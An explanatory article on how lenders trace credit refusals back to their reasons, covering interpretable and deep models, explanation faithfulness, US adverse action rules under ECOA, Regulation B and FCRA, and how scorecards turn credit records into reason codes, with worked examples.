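# Deep neural networks, traceable features and the duty to explain regulated decisions

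## What it means to trace a decision back to its reasons

Tracing a decision back to its reasons means following it back through a statistical model to the items of data that produced it. Banks, insurers and public authorities use such models to help decide who gets a loan or how much a policy costs. In some of these fields, above all consumer credit, the law requires the decision-maker to tell people why a decision went against them. Whether a lender can do so truthfully depends a good deal on the kind of model it uses. Tracing a decision takes minutes when people built the model from a few named quantities. A deep neural network forms its own intermediate quantities during training, and researchers have no complete method for translating those into reasons a person would recognise.

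### One refused application

In an invented example, a woman applies for an $8,000 loan. Her credit file lists a card with a $4,600 balance and a $5,000 limit, one payment that arrived 34 days late, and an oldest account opened 14 months ago. The lender's software turns these records into features. A feature is any quantity that a model takes as input or computes on the way to its output. The three features here are the share of her credit limit in use (92%), the number of late payments in the past year (1), and the age of her oldest account in months (14).

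The model then combines the features into a score. Many credit models do this in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 50% chance of default has log-odds of 0, and a 20% chance has log-odds of about −1.39. The scale suits addition, because any sum, however large or small, converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the lender's formula is:

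log-odds of default = −3.0 + 2.0 × (share of limit in use) + 0.6 × (late payments) − 0.01 × (age of oldest account)

For this applicant the sum is −3.0 + 1.84 + 0.60 − 0.14 = −0.70, which corresponds to a 33% chance of default. The lender refuses anyone above a cutoff of 20%, so it refuses her.

To trace the refusal back to its reasons, we have to explain why her score was high enough to put her over the cutoff, which requires comparing her with someone else. A typical approved applicant uses 30% of the limit, has paid everything on time and has held an account for 84 months. That person's log-odds are −3.24, a risk of about 4%. Hers are 2.54 higher, of which 1.24 comes from the share of the limit in use, 0.70 from the young account and 0.60 from the late payment. The main reason for the refusal is therefore that her balance is high relative to her limit, which can be checked against two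 numbers in her file. If one card statement shows that the limit was typed in wrongly and is really $15,000, the share in use drops to 31%, her estimated risk drops to 13%, and she gets the loan.

### Where features come from

A person defined and named each of those three features before training began. Such features are hand-engineered, and making good ones takes knowledge of the field. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), reviewing deep learning for *Nature*, used an example with animal photographs to explain why simple models need them. Two photographs of a Samoyed in different poses may have little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose look much alike. A weighted sum of raw pixels cannot group the two Samoyeds together and separate them from the wolf. Either an engineer designs features that ignore pose and capture what distinguishes the animals, or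 the model has to learn such features itself.

Deep neural networks learn features from examples. A network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and passes it through a simple non-linear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are adjustable, and a large network has hundreds of millions of them or more. During training, a program feeds in examples with known outcomes and measures the error in the output. It then works backwards from the last layer to the first, calculating whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. This calculation is called backpropagation. The program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process on many small batches of examples until the error stops falling.

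Nobody specifies what a unit in the middle of the network should measure. Its output is still a feature, and together these features make up the network's learned representation. In image networks, early features typically respond to edges, and later ones to arrangements of edges and then to parts of objects. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) attribute the success of deep networks to this layering, in which features combine in many ways into more abstract ones. They also recall that computer vision quickly dropped hand-engineered methods after a deep network almost halved the error rate in the field's best-known competition in 2012.

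Lending has moved more slowly. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes the change at Nubank, a digital bank. Its earlier credit model used 291 tabular features, including credit bureau scores and averages such as a customer's spending over a given period. The new model, nuFormer, adds a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which reads the transactions themselves. Each transaction becomes a short string of codes for its direction (money in or out), its amount (in one of 21 bands), the month, day and weekday, and the text of its description. Nubank first trains the transformer to predict the next code in a customer's history, then to predict which customers will fall behind on payments. The transformer condenses each history into a list of numbers (1,024 in the larger version), which another network combines with the tabular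 features.

The bank measured the gain in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a customer who defaults) above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. nuFormer improved on the old model by 1.25% in relative terms, enough to lift an AUC of 0.800 to 0.810, and Nubank now uses it for more than 100 million customers. The tabular features were still useful, since in a smaller test a model with only those features beat one with only the transformer. But nuFormer had made some of the hand-crafted transaction features redundant, and the engineers could delete 90% of the redundant ones without loss. Unlike any of the 1,024 numbers, a deleted feature such as average monthly spending has a name that a loan officer could put in a letter. Revolut, another digital bank, has taken the same approach with models of up to a billion parameters,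 and *PRAGMA* (2026) reports that the larger ones did much better on credit scoring.

### Meaningful inputs, readable arithmetic, faithful reasons

Nubank's earlier model was no simple formula either. It used gradient-boosted trees, which are very common in credit. A decision tree puts yes-or-no questions to each case ("Is more than 80% of the limit in use?", then perhaps "Any late payments?") until the case arrives at a leaf, and each leaf carries a number. One tree is usually too weak to be of use. As XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains, the model therefore adds up many:

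score = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

Here x stands for the applicant's features and each f for one tree. Training adds the trees one at a time, choosing each to reduce as much as possible the error left by the sum of the earlier trees, so the tenth tree makes sense only as a correction to the first nine.

Suppose a model has 500 trees, each four questions deep, and every question concerns a feature with a plain name. The refused applicant's score is the sum of 500 leaf values, drawn from as many as 8,000. The share of her credit limit in use may appear in 300 of the trees, combined with different questions in each. A computer can print the whole list of values, but no line gives the effect of her card balance. Even though every feature has a plain name, nobody could read the list and say why she was refused.

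*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates two properties that people often conflate when they call a model "explainable". A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has its own intuitive meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these properties.

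A calculation can also be easy to follow even when the quantities in it have no clear meaning. According to Braithwaite and colleagues, Revolut's developers tested PRAGMA partly with linear probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers that the network produces. A weighted sum is easy to read, but reading it explains nothing if those numbers have no names. Lipton denied that linear models are always easier to interpret than deep networks, because a linear model often needs heavily processed features to compete, whereas a network can work from raw data that anyone would recognise. That argument is weaker for credit than it seems. A single supermarket purchase is easy to understand, but lenders don't refuse loans over one purchase. The useful information is in patterns across hundreds of purchases, which the network stores as unnamed numbers.

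Faithfulness, a separate property, is how accurately a stated reason reflects what the model did for a particular input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the reason sounds. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes that explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

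A lender can give an unfaithful reason even for a decision made with the three-term formula. Suppose a clerk writes "late payment" on the refusal because applicants readily accept that reason. The late payment contributed 0.60 to the gap, while the card balance contributed 1.24. Without the late payment, the applicant's estimated risk would still have been 21%, and the lender would still have refused her. Conversely, a reason drawn from an unreadable model may be correct, but it is hard to find out whether it is.

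An explanation can match a model's predictions without being faithful to how the model reached them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Because race correlates with both, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, and so give a reason that the original never used. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable and would rather measure degrees of it, for a given model or a given range of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as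 an open validation problem, which researchers approach through indirect tests whose results vary with the task and the model.

### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

A lender that must give reasons can get them in two ways. It can use an interpretable model, whose structure a person can read and check, like the formula above. Or it can build whatever model predicts best and use a separate method to explain the outputs, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning explainability in finance*, took the second approach at the Bank of England for a model of mortgage defaults. Their method changes the inputs and records how the outputs change, without examining the model's inner workings.

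Explaining a model's decisions after the fact doesn't require giving up accuracy, and Lipton remarks that people may well explain their own decisions the same way. But *findr* (2026), a paper on credit risk, points out that such an explanation "is not the fitted function itself", so something has to guarantee that the two agree. Rudin considers that gap reason enough to prefer interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. Claims that a model is interpretable need checking too. Some researchers treated attention weights, which govern how much a network draws on each part of its input, as a built-in explanation, until later tests cast doubt on them. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an inherently interpretable model should face the same tests as any other. The check is trivial when the model is a sum of three terms.

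An explanation of one decision is also different from an account of the whole model. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) uses the standard terms "local" for an explanation of a single case and "global" for one that describes, for example, how much weight income carries across all cases. In the three-term formula the two are nearly the same, because the coefficient of 2.0 applies to everyone. With boosted trees they can differ. The share of the limit in use might be the most influential feature across all applicants, while one man was refused mainly because he opened his only account two months ago. A letter that gave him the share of the limit in use as the main reason would misinform him.

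### Who needs trace-back

The applicant has the most immediate use for an explanation. According to Górski, an explanation can provide understanding, grounds for contesting the decision, and a course of action that might change it. Contesting is the most demanding of these. Lipton suggests that it requires falsifiable reasons and a way to revise the decision if they prove false. "Your balance is 92% of your limit" meets the first condition, but a statement that the 412th number in her profile was unusually large does not, because she has no means of disputing it.

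The lender needs reasons to put in its letters, and it needs to catch its own mistakes. At Nubank, an automated comparison of current records with older snapshots revealed that early repayments on buy-now-pay-later purchases were changing the timestamps of past transactions, which leaked future information into the data. To discover this, someone had to follow the data back to its origin but did not have to interpret the model's weights. This part of tracing a decision can be done for any model.

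Banks also employ validators, staff independent of the developers, who judge whether a model is sound before and during its use. Validators focus less on individual applicants than on the model's overall behavior, such as whether predicted risk rises with debt as it should or whether a feature stands in for ethnicity. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), written for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed the guidance on such work in five countries. Much of that guidance depends on explainability without mentioning it. US guidance, for instance, called for business units to be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs make no sense.

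Regulators rely on the same material to check that a bank is complying with the law and holding enough capital. They need far more technical detail than a customer does. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a supervisor is unlikely to trust results it cannot understand, but they would still let banks use some poorly explainable models where performance is clearly better and adequate safeguards are in place.

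When a dispute reaches court, the court has to test the stated reason against evidence. Górski cites a 2022 judgment in which the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised that AI systems can produce decisions whose reasoning nobody can trace. The people affected may then lose their right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, because neither they nor the judge can establish what there is to challenge.

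## What US law requires when credit is refused

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit to the woman with the $4,600 card balance has to tell her why. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) imposes this duty. Congress passed the act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The Federal Reserve wrote Regulation B to implement the act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation in 2011, according to the history in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Section 1002.9 of the regulation contains the rules on explaining a refusal.

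A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse action notice. It must also give one when it closes an account or worsens its terms, unless it does the same to all or nearly all accounts of that class. For a new application, the lender has 30 days to give notice after receiving all the information it normally considers. The notice can state the reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them.

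The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives two purposes for the duty, citing the Senate report on the 1976 amendments and a 1983 appeals court decision, *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation*. One is to deter and expose discrimination, since a bad motive is harder to hide when a lender must explain each refusal. The other is to educate applicants, who can then improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake. For example, if an applicant was refused because of a mistyped credit limit, a letter that mentions her balance relative to her limit gives her a good chance of noticing the error.

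Both purposes depend on the stated reasons being true. A lender that refused someone because of her national origin could hide this by writing "insufficient income", and an honest lender that named the wrong factor would lead the applicant to work on something that had not counted against her.

### Specific reasons, taken from what the lender scored

Under section 1002.9(b)(2), the reasons a lender gives must be specific and indicate the principal grounds for the decision. It is not enough to cite internal standards or policies, or to say that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score. A statement such as "your estimated risk was 33% and our limit is 20%" is therefore insufficient, even though its numbers are exact.

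Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that relies on a credit scoring system may give only factors that the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. These rules come close to legally requiring faithfulness. The clerk who wrote only "late payment" on the refusal would violate them by leaving out the card balance.

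A lender must disclose its actual principal reasons for refusing credit, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with repaying a loan. If the age of her car was one of them, the lender must disclose "age of automobile". But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the commentary accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence".

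That concession makes compliance much easier for a lender with a complicated model, in which the effect of one factor may depend on several others. It also weakens the educational purpose. Most people can guess whether a longer residence helps or hurts an application, but someone who owns a six-year-old car and reads "age of automobile" can't tell whether the lender would have preferred a newer car or an older one.

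Many lenders combine a score with human judgment, and the reasons they give must come from the stage at which the application failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the lender gives factors that were scored. If the applicant passed the score but a loan officer refused her, the lender gives what the officer reviewed, even if the score had used the same facts. If her score fell between passing and failing and an officer decided against her, the reasons must come from both stages. Some lenders also refuse automatically over a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, and they must then disclose that fact. To trace a decision, the lender therefore needs records showing which stage produced the refusal before anyone examines the model.

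### Choosing the principal reasons

The regulation does not specify how many reasons a lender must give. The commentary states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, which lenders can easily mistake for a limit. This advice can conflict with the ban on omitting a principal reason. The conflict does not arise with a three-term formula, but in a model with 291 features, like Nubank's earlier one, twenty features might each add a similar small amount to the applicant's risk. The commentary does not define "principal", so the lender has to decide which of those features count as principal reasons.

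The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit score, both dating from 1982. In the first, the lender picks the factors on which the refused applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. In the second, it makes the same comparison with the average for all applicants. A lender may use a different method if the results are substantially similar to those of either.

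The two comparisons can produce different letters. Suppose applicants who only just pass have, on average, a card balance at 70% of their credit limit, 0.5 late payments and an oldest account opened 12 months ago. Under the three-term formula, the refused woman's log-odds of default are higher than theirs by 0.44 because of her card balance and by 0.30 because of her late payment. The age of her account counts very slightly in her favor. Now suppose the averages for all applicants are 55% of the limit, 0.4 late payments and 100 months. Compared with those averages, the age of her account adds 0.86 to her log-odds, her card balance adds 0.74 and her late payment adds 0.36.

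One letter would list the card balance first and not mention the age of the account, while the other would list the age of the account first. Both follow the commentary and describe the model correctly. The lender may choose either, but the comparison with people who barely passed is probably more useful to her because it concerns what kept her from getting a loan.

Each method requires every factor to have its own score, as in a scorecard. Gradient-boosted trees and neural networks do not give factors separate scores. A lender that uses them must first divide the output among the factors some other way, and the commentary does not explain how.

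### The key factors behind a credit score

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a decision rests wholly or partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file on a borrower. A lender that uses a credit score in refusing someone credit must disclose the score and the "key factors" that hurt it. The statutory definition, as quoted by the CFPB, covers all the relevant elements or reasons that lowered the person's score, in order of their effect. The list is generally limited to four factors, or five if one is the number of inquiries made about the person's credit. The FCRA also requires employers, landlords and insurers to give notice when they act against someone on the basis of a consumer report.

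Key factors explain a credit score, but ECOA requires the reasons for the lender's decision. A credit bureau might have lowered the woman's score mainly because she had recently opened an account, while the lender, using its own model, refused her mainly because of her card balance. The lender would then have to tell her both, and the CFPB states explicitly that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA. Telling her that the lender consulted a credit report doesn't satisfy it either. If the lender refused her because the report showed unpaid debts, the notice has to mention those debts.

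### Guidance on complex models, issued and withdrawn

By 2020 lenders were asking how rules written for scorecards applied to machine learning. In a blog post that year, *Innovation spotlight*, the CFPB acknowledged that uncertainty about the rules might be slowing the adoption of AI in lending, and it pointed to the rules' "built-in flexibility". Lenders need not explain how a factor affected the decision, and they may give reasons that do not appear on any standard form. The CFPB thought this flexibility could help lenders whose models rely on unintuitive relationships, as long as the lenders knew the variables and the key reasons.

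That condition is hard to meet with a deep network, and the CFPB treated it as unsettled. It invited work on how to select principal reasons, given that its two example methods were almost forty years old. It asked how accurate explanation methods are, "particularly as applied to deep learning", and how to describe unfamiliar kinds of data in words consumers would understand. It also offered lenders ways to test new disclosures with some legal protection.

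The agency then took a firmer tone. In Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, it affirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use a complex algorithm. It later added a warning to the top of the 2020 post, saying that the post's account of the law was incomplete and that creditors may not use technology that leaves them unable to give accurate reasons.

Circular 2023-03 followed in September 2023 and covered the checklist of common reasons on the CFPB's sample forms. Lenders may use the checklist only if it contains their true reasons. If a reason is missing, the lender must change the form or write the reason under "other" rather than tick the closest box.

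The CFPB gave examples of reasons that would probably be too vague. One was "insufficient projected income" when a model had refused someone because of her profession, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered only as a guide to future income. Another was "purchasing history" when a lender had cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped. The lender would probably have to mention the type of shop, its location or the goods. The agency cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that a card company, CompuCredit, had cut credit limits over purchases at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. Even if the notice is accurate, using such a factor may still be illegal discrimination.

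*CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), a law firm's commentary in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, accused the agency of "overt suspicion towards AI and machine learning". The circular does dwell on surveillance and unfamiliar data, but its central requirement has little to do with AI. A lender using a paper scorecard that gave points for profession would have had to send the same letter.

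On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* also lists Circular 2022-01, which had set up the system of circulars. The withdrawal did not relax the requirements for the reasons lenders give, because the circulars were statements of policy and imposed no legal requirements of their own. The duty to give specific reasons is in the statute, the accuracy requirement is in the official commentary, and the warning against ticking the closest box is in an appendix to Regulation B. Lenders did lose a set of worked examples and an indication of how the agency meant to enforce the law.

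### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB amended Regulation B in a final rule published on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The main change was to end disparate-impact liability, also called the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no legitimate justification. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special purpose credit programs, which lenders design for groups that would otherwise have trouble borrowing.

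The CFPB argued from the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. It found none of the language about effects that has led the Supreme Court to allow claims based on effects under other laws. The Federal Reserve had based the effects test on the legislative history, especially the 1976 Senate report. The CFPB had drawn the two purposes of the notices from the same report, but the notices do not depend on it as the effects test did, because Congress wrote the duty to give reasons into the act.

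The rule left that duty in place. Notices are not among the three subjects it amended, and the CFPB's overview of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists notification of adverse action. The commentary on specific reasons also remains. A separate rule of May 1, 2026, removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report to the government on small-business loans. Small-business applicants keep their rights to an explanation, but outsiders will find it harder to look for patterns across many refusals.

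The end of the effects test under ECOA weakens lenders' incentive to trace what the features in their models represent. The old commentary warned that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be open to challenge because of their effects. Lenders therefore had a reason to find out whether a feature stood in for race or sex, whatever reasons they gave in their refusal letters. They still have some reason to check, because intentional discrimination remains illegal and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. A notice to one applicant is a poor substitute for this check because it may show that her postal code counted against her, but not how the model treats thousands of other people.

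Consumer advocates have attacked the rule, as in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers challenged it in federal court in Massachusetts, according to the center's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Massachusetts case concerns the three amended subjects, so the duty to give reasons does not depend on its outcome.

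### What bank supervisors expect of the model

Banks also answer to their supervisors for the models they use. From 2011, the main US text was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). Model risk here means the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The guidance mainly addresses losses to the bank and gives applicants no right to an explanation.

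The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It covers methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A scorecard fitted to past loans would be covered, but a fixed rule that refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy would not.

The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they may act if poor handling of model risk leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

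Its scope excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It covers other AI models, including neural networks that estimate the chance of default. The boundary may be hard to apply to networks like Nubank's nuFormer, whose training begins much like a language model's. But nuFormer is ultimately used for ordinary credit scoring, which is a good argument for including it.

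The most important passage for traceability concerns "conceptual soundness", or whether a model's design makes sense for its purpose. Validators can examine the theory behind a simple model directly. For other models, the regulators write that alternatives "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank can therefore defend a network by testing how its outputs respond to its inputs or by comparing it with a simpler model, even if nobody can name the network's internal features. The regulators also say that risk rises with complexity, and they expect closer scrutiny of models that matter more to the business.

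The rest of the guidance applies to every kind of model. Banks should generally validate a model before they first use it, and they should compare its predictions with what borrowers later did. Independent experts should be able to challenge a model and get it changed. A bank that buys a model from a vendor may never see the code or the data, but it should still understand how the model works and check its performance.

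A bank could follow SR 26-2 carefully and still routinely send refusal letters that violate Regulation B. A validator may establish that predicted risk rises with debt across the whole portfolio, but a separate program may still pick the wrong four reasons for one applicant.

### Whether the law rules out deep networks

Section 1002.9 and its commentary govern what the lender tells the applicant, and they do not mention any type of model. They do not ban deep networks in lending or require features that a person has defined and named, though people sometimes claim they do. In a 2020 post, the CFPB treated machine learning as compatible with the rules. By then it had issued a no-action letter, a form of regulatory assurance, to Upstart, a company that used machine learning to make credit decisions.

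The best support for a ban is the warning that the agency later added to that post, but even this amounts to a condition. A lender may use any kind of model as long as it can give accurate reasons, and may not use one otherwise. A bank that uses a neural network would therefore comply if it had a reliable way of explaining it, while a bank that uses a ten-line scorecard could still fail to comply if a clerk carelessly gave the wrong reasons.

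The claim about hand-engineered features is better supported. Every example in the commentary is a fact that a person could name, such as length of residence or age of automobile. The commentary requires the lender to describe the factors "actually considered or scored", and it is not obvious what those are when a network's inputs are raw transactions. The network's internal features have no names to put in a letter, and a single transaction will rarely be a principal reason for a refusal.

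The lender needs something in between, such as "frequent cash advances in the past three months". It can calculate that quantity after the fact, and the regulation does not require anyone to have defined it before training. But the lender must have grounds for believing that the score depended on cash advances and not on something correlated with them. An additive formula with hand-engineered features is itself that evidence, whereas a lender using a network has to produce the evidence by testing.

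It is unclear how much evidence would be enough. The commentary requires accuracy but sets no test for it or acceptable error rate, and Circular 2023-03 set neither before it was withdrawn. A cautious lender may conclude that it should use only models whose reasons it can prove with simple arithmetic. The text does not require this, but it is a sensible way to limit legal risk, particularly as state officials, other federal regulators and courts also enforce consumer credit law.

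Named features don't guarantee that a lender can explain a refusal, though some lenders may assume they do. A model built from boosted trees can have named features and still be unreadable. A name can also be too broad. If the lender's software infers a feature called "income potential" from the applicant's profession, the letter would have to mention the profession.

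## How a scorecard turns records into reasons

A scorecard is an additive credit model that assigns points to each band of each feature and adds up the points an applicant receives. Lenders relied on scorecards long before machine learning, and scorecards suit the duty to give reasons because every point gained or lost belongs to one named feature. The steps from a credit file to a refusal letter are easiest to follow for one person, so this section returns to the woman with the $4,600 card balance.

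### From credit records to features

A US credit record mainly lists a person's accounts, with their limits, balances and payment histories. It also lists unpaid bills that went to collection agencies, certain public records, and inquiries from lenders. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) used records from the credit bureau TransUnion covering about 300,000 people and some 3.7 million accounts.

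A scorecard can't use such lists directly, because it needs the same set of numbers for everyone. TransUnion therefore also supplied 312 ready-made features, each a fixed calculation on the record, such as the age of a person's oldest account. Another common feature is utilization, the share of the credit limit in use (balance ÷ limit).

Months since delinquency is the number of months from a person's last late payment to the date of the record. For this applicant it is less than 12. People who have never paid late have no such number, so developers put them in a separate group.

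Every feature leaves out some information from the record. Utilization, for example, is 92% both for someone who owes $4,600 on a $5,000 limit and for someone who owes $46,000 on a $50,000 limit.

### Bands and weight of evidence

The developer next cuts each feature into bands. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (Szepannek, 2020) reports that many practitioners consider this the most important part of the job. Software proposes the edges, and an analyst checks and adjusts them one feature at a time. Bands let a simple sum of points follow a curved relationship between a feature and risk. If risk hardly changes below 30% utilization and climbs steeply above 70%, the points can change little in the lower range and sharply in the upper one.

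To give each band a value, the developer takes past borrowers and sorts them into good and bad. "Bad" often means at least 90 days overdue within two years. The weight of evidence (WoE) of a band compares how common it is in the two groups. With the sign convention of *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025), it is

WoE = ln(share of good borrowers in the band ÷ share of bad borrowers in the band)

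A positive value marks a band that is safer than average. Some authors invert the ratio, which reverses every sign. A band with no bad borrowers would have an infinite weight, so software usually adds a small constant to the counts.

The logarithm makes the weights fit a model that works in log-odds. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of repaying within a band equal the log-odds for all borrowers plus the band's WoE. Suppose nine in ten borrowers repay, so the overall odds of repaying are 9 to 1. In a band that holds 15% of the good borrowers and 45% of the bad ones, the odds are a third of that, or 3 to 1. The band's WoE is ln(1/3), or about −1.10.

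The table gives invented figures for a scorecard with two features. The applicant is in the worst band of both.

| Feature | Band | Good borrowers | Bad borrowers | WoE | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | Under 30% | 50% | 20% | +0.92 | +21.15 |
| | 30–70% | 35% | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| | Over 70% | 15% | 45% | −1.10 | −25.36 |
| Last delinquency | Never | 70% | 40% | +0.56 | +14.53 |
| | Over 12 months ago | 20% | 25% | −0.22 | −5.79 |
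| | Within 12 months | 10% | 35% | −1.25 | −32.53 |

A single number, the information value (IV), summarizes how well a whole feature separates good borrowers from bad:

IV = sum over bands of (share of good − share of bad) × WoE

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that the sum equals the Jeffreys divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here utilization has an IV of 0.60 and delinquency 0.49, so utilization is the better predictor on its own. Developers use the measure to choose features and to decide whether another band is useful.

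### From weights to points

Logistic regression combines the features. It estimates a constant a and one coefficient β per feature, choosing the values that make the observed repayments and defaults most probable:

ln(odds of repaying) = a + β₁ × WoE₁ + β₂ × WoE₂

If utilization were the only feature, its coefficient would be 1, because its WoE is already the right shift in log-odds. In the example, the coefficients are 0.8 for utilization and 0.9 for delinquency. Values below 1 would be expected if people who use most of their limit also tend to pay late, because the two features would then carry some of the same information.

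Log-odds are awkward for staff to work with, so developers convert them to points. Siddiqi's *Credit Risk Scorecards* (2006) describes the usual scale, on which a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repaying:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

factor = 20 ÷ ln 2 = 28.85

If 20 points double the odds and a score of 600 stands for odds of 50 to 1, the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 50 = 487.12. The scale has no effect on who ranks above whom. The points for a band are then

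points = factor × β × WoE

For utilization above 70% that is 28.85 × 0.8 × (−1.10), or −25.36.

Suppose the regression's constant is ln 9, or 2.20, so that an applicant with no points added or deducted scores 550.5. The woman loses 25.4 points for utilization and 32.5 for her late payment, so she scores 492.6. Her odds of repaying are therefore about 1.2 to 1, which is a 45% chance of default. Her lender's cutoff, a 20% chance of default, is 527 points on this scale, so she is 34 points short.

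Real scorecards have the same structure with more rows. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) describes one with 16 features, built from 10,459 records of people who had requested home equity credit lines. A borrower gains 8 points for using up to about 26% of revolving credit, loses 3 for using between 26% and 59%, and loses 13 for using more.

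### The choice of benchmark

Each feature has a sentence that someone wrote in advance, identified by a reason code. When a lender refuses an application, software ranks the features by points lost and prints the sentences for the top few. FICO (2013), the company behind the most widely known US credit scores, has published its list. Two entries would suit this applicant: "Time since delinquency is too recent or unknown" and "Proportion of balances to credit limits on revolving accounts is too high".

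She can learn the direction of the problem from those sentences, though US rules do not require them to include it. But "too recent or unknown" covers both a person who paid late last month and a person whose record has no date, and the two would need to respond differently. *ReasonCode*, VantageScore's online lookup for its competing score, adds a short paragraph on why each factor matters.

Someone has to decide what counts as losing points before the software can rank the features. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes "points below maximum" as an industry standard. This method compares the applicant with the best possible band of each feature, which is why people with excellent scores still receive reason codes. These codes generally show where they fell just short of the maximum, according to myFICO's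 *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*

Siddiqi prefers a neutral score, the points a feature would give at a WoE of zero. A WoE of zero means that the feature does not change the estimate. Siddiqi describes it as the level at which good and bad are equally likely, but that is true only if the sample contains equal numbers of each.

A lender can also compare the applicant with people who passed, as one of the methods in the Regulation B commentary does. Suppose that applicants who passed by fewer than 40 points average +8 on utilization and −2 on delinquency. The three comparisons give these results:

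| Benchmark | Points lost on utilization | Points lost on delinquency | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best band of each feature | 46.5 | 47.1 | Delinquency |
| WoE of zero | 25.4 | 32.5 | Delinquency |
| Average of those who narrowly passed | 33.4 | 30.5 | Utilization |

Her record and her score are the same in every row. Utilization ranks first in the last row because the people who narrowly passed had mostly kept their balances low but had patchy payment histories, so her late payment sets her apart from them less than her utilization does.

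Anyone can read the whole model, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which row the lender should use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the law doesn't make any single method mandatory. Some lenders may make the choice through a software setting, since SAS's *Features List* offers the neutral score and the weighted average of all applicants as alternatives. A lender should at least choose its benchmark in advance, because otherwise it could always pick the more convenient reason for each applicant.

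The choice of comparison group can change the order of reasons. Sudjianto and Burakov compared each refused applicant first with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, then with the narrowly passing applicants most similar to that person. The leading reason changed for 32% of refusals. They used simulated data and boosted trees, so the figure for a scorecard could be quite different.

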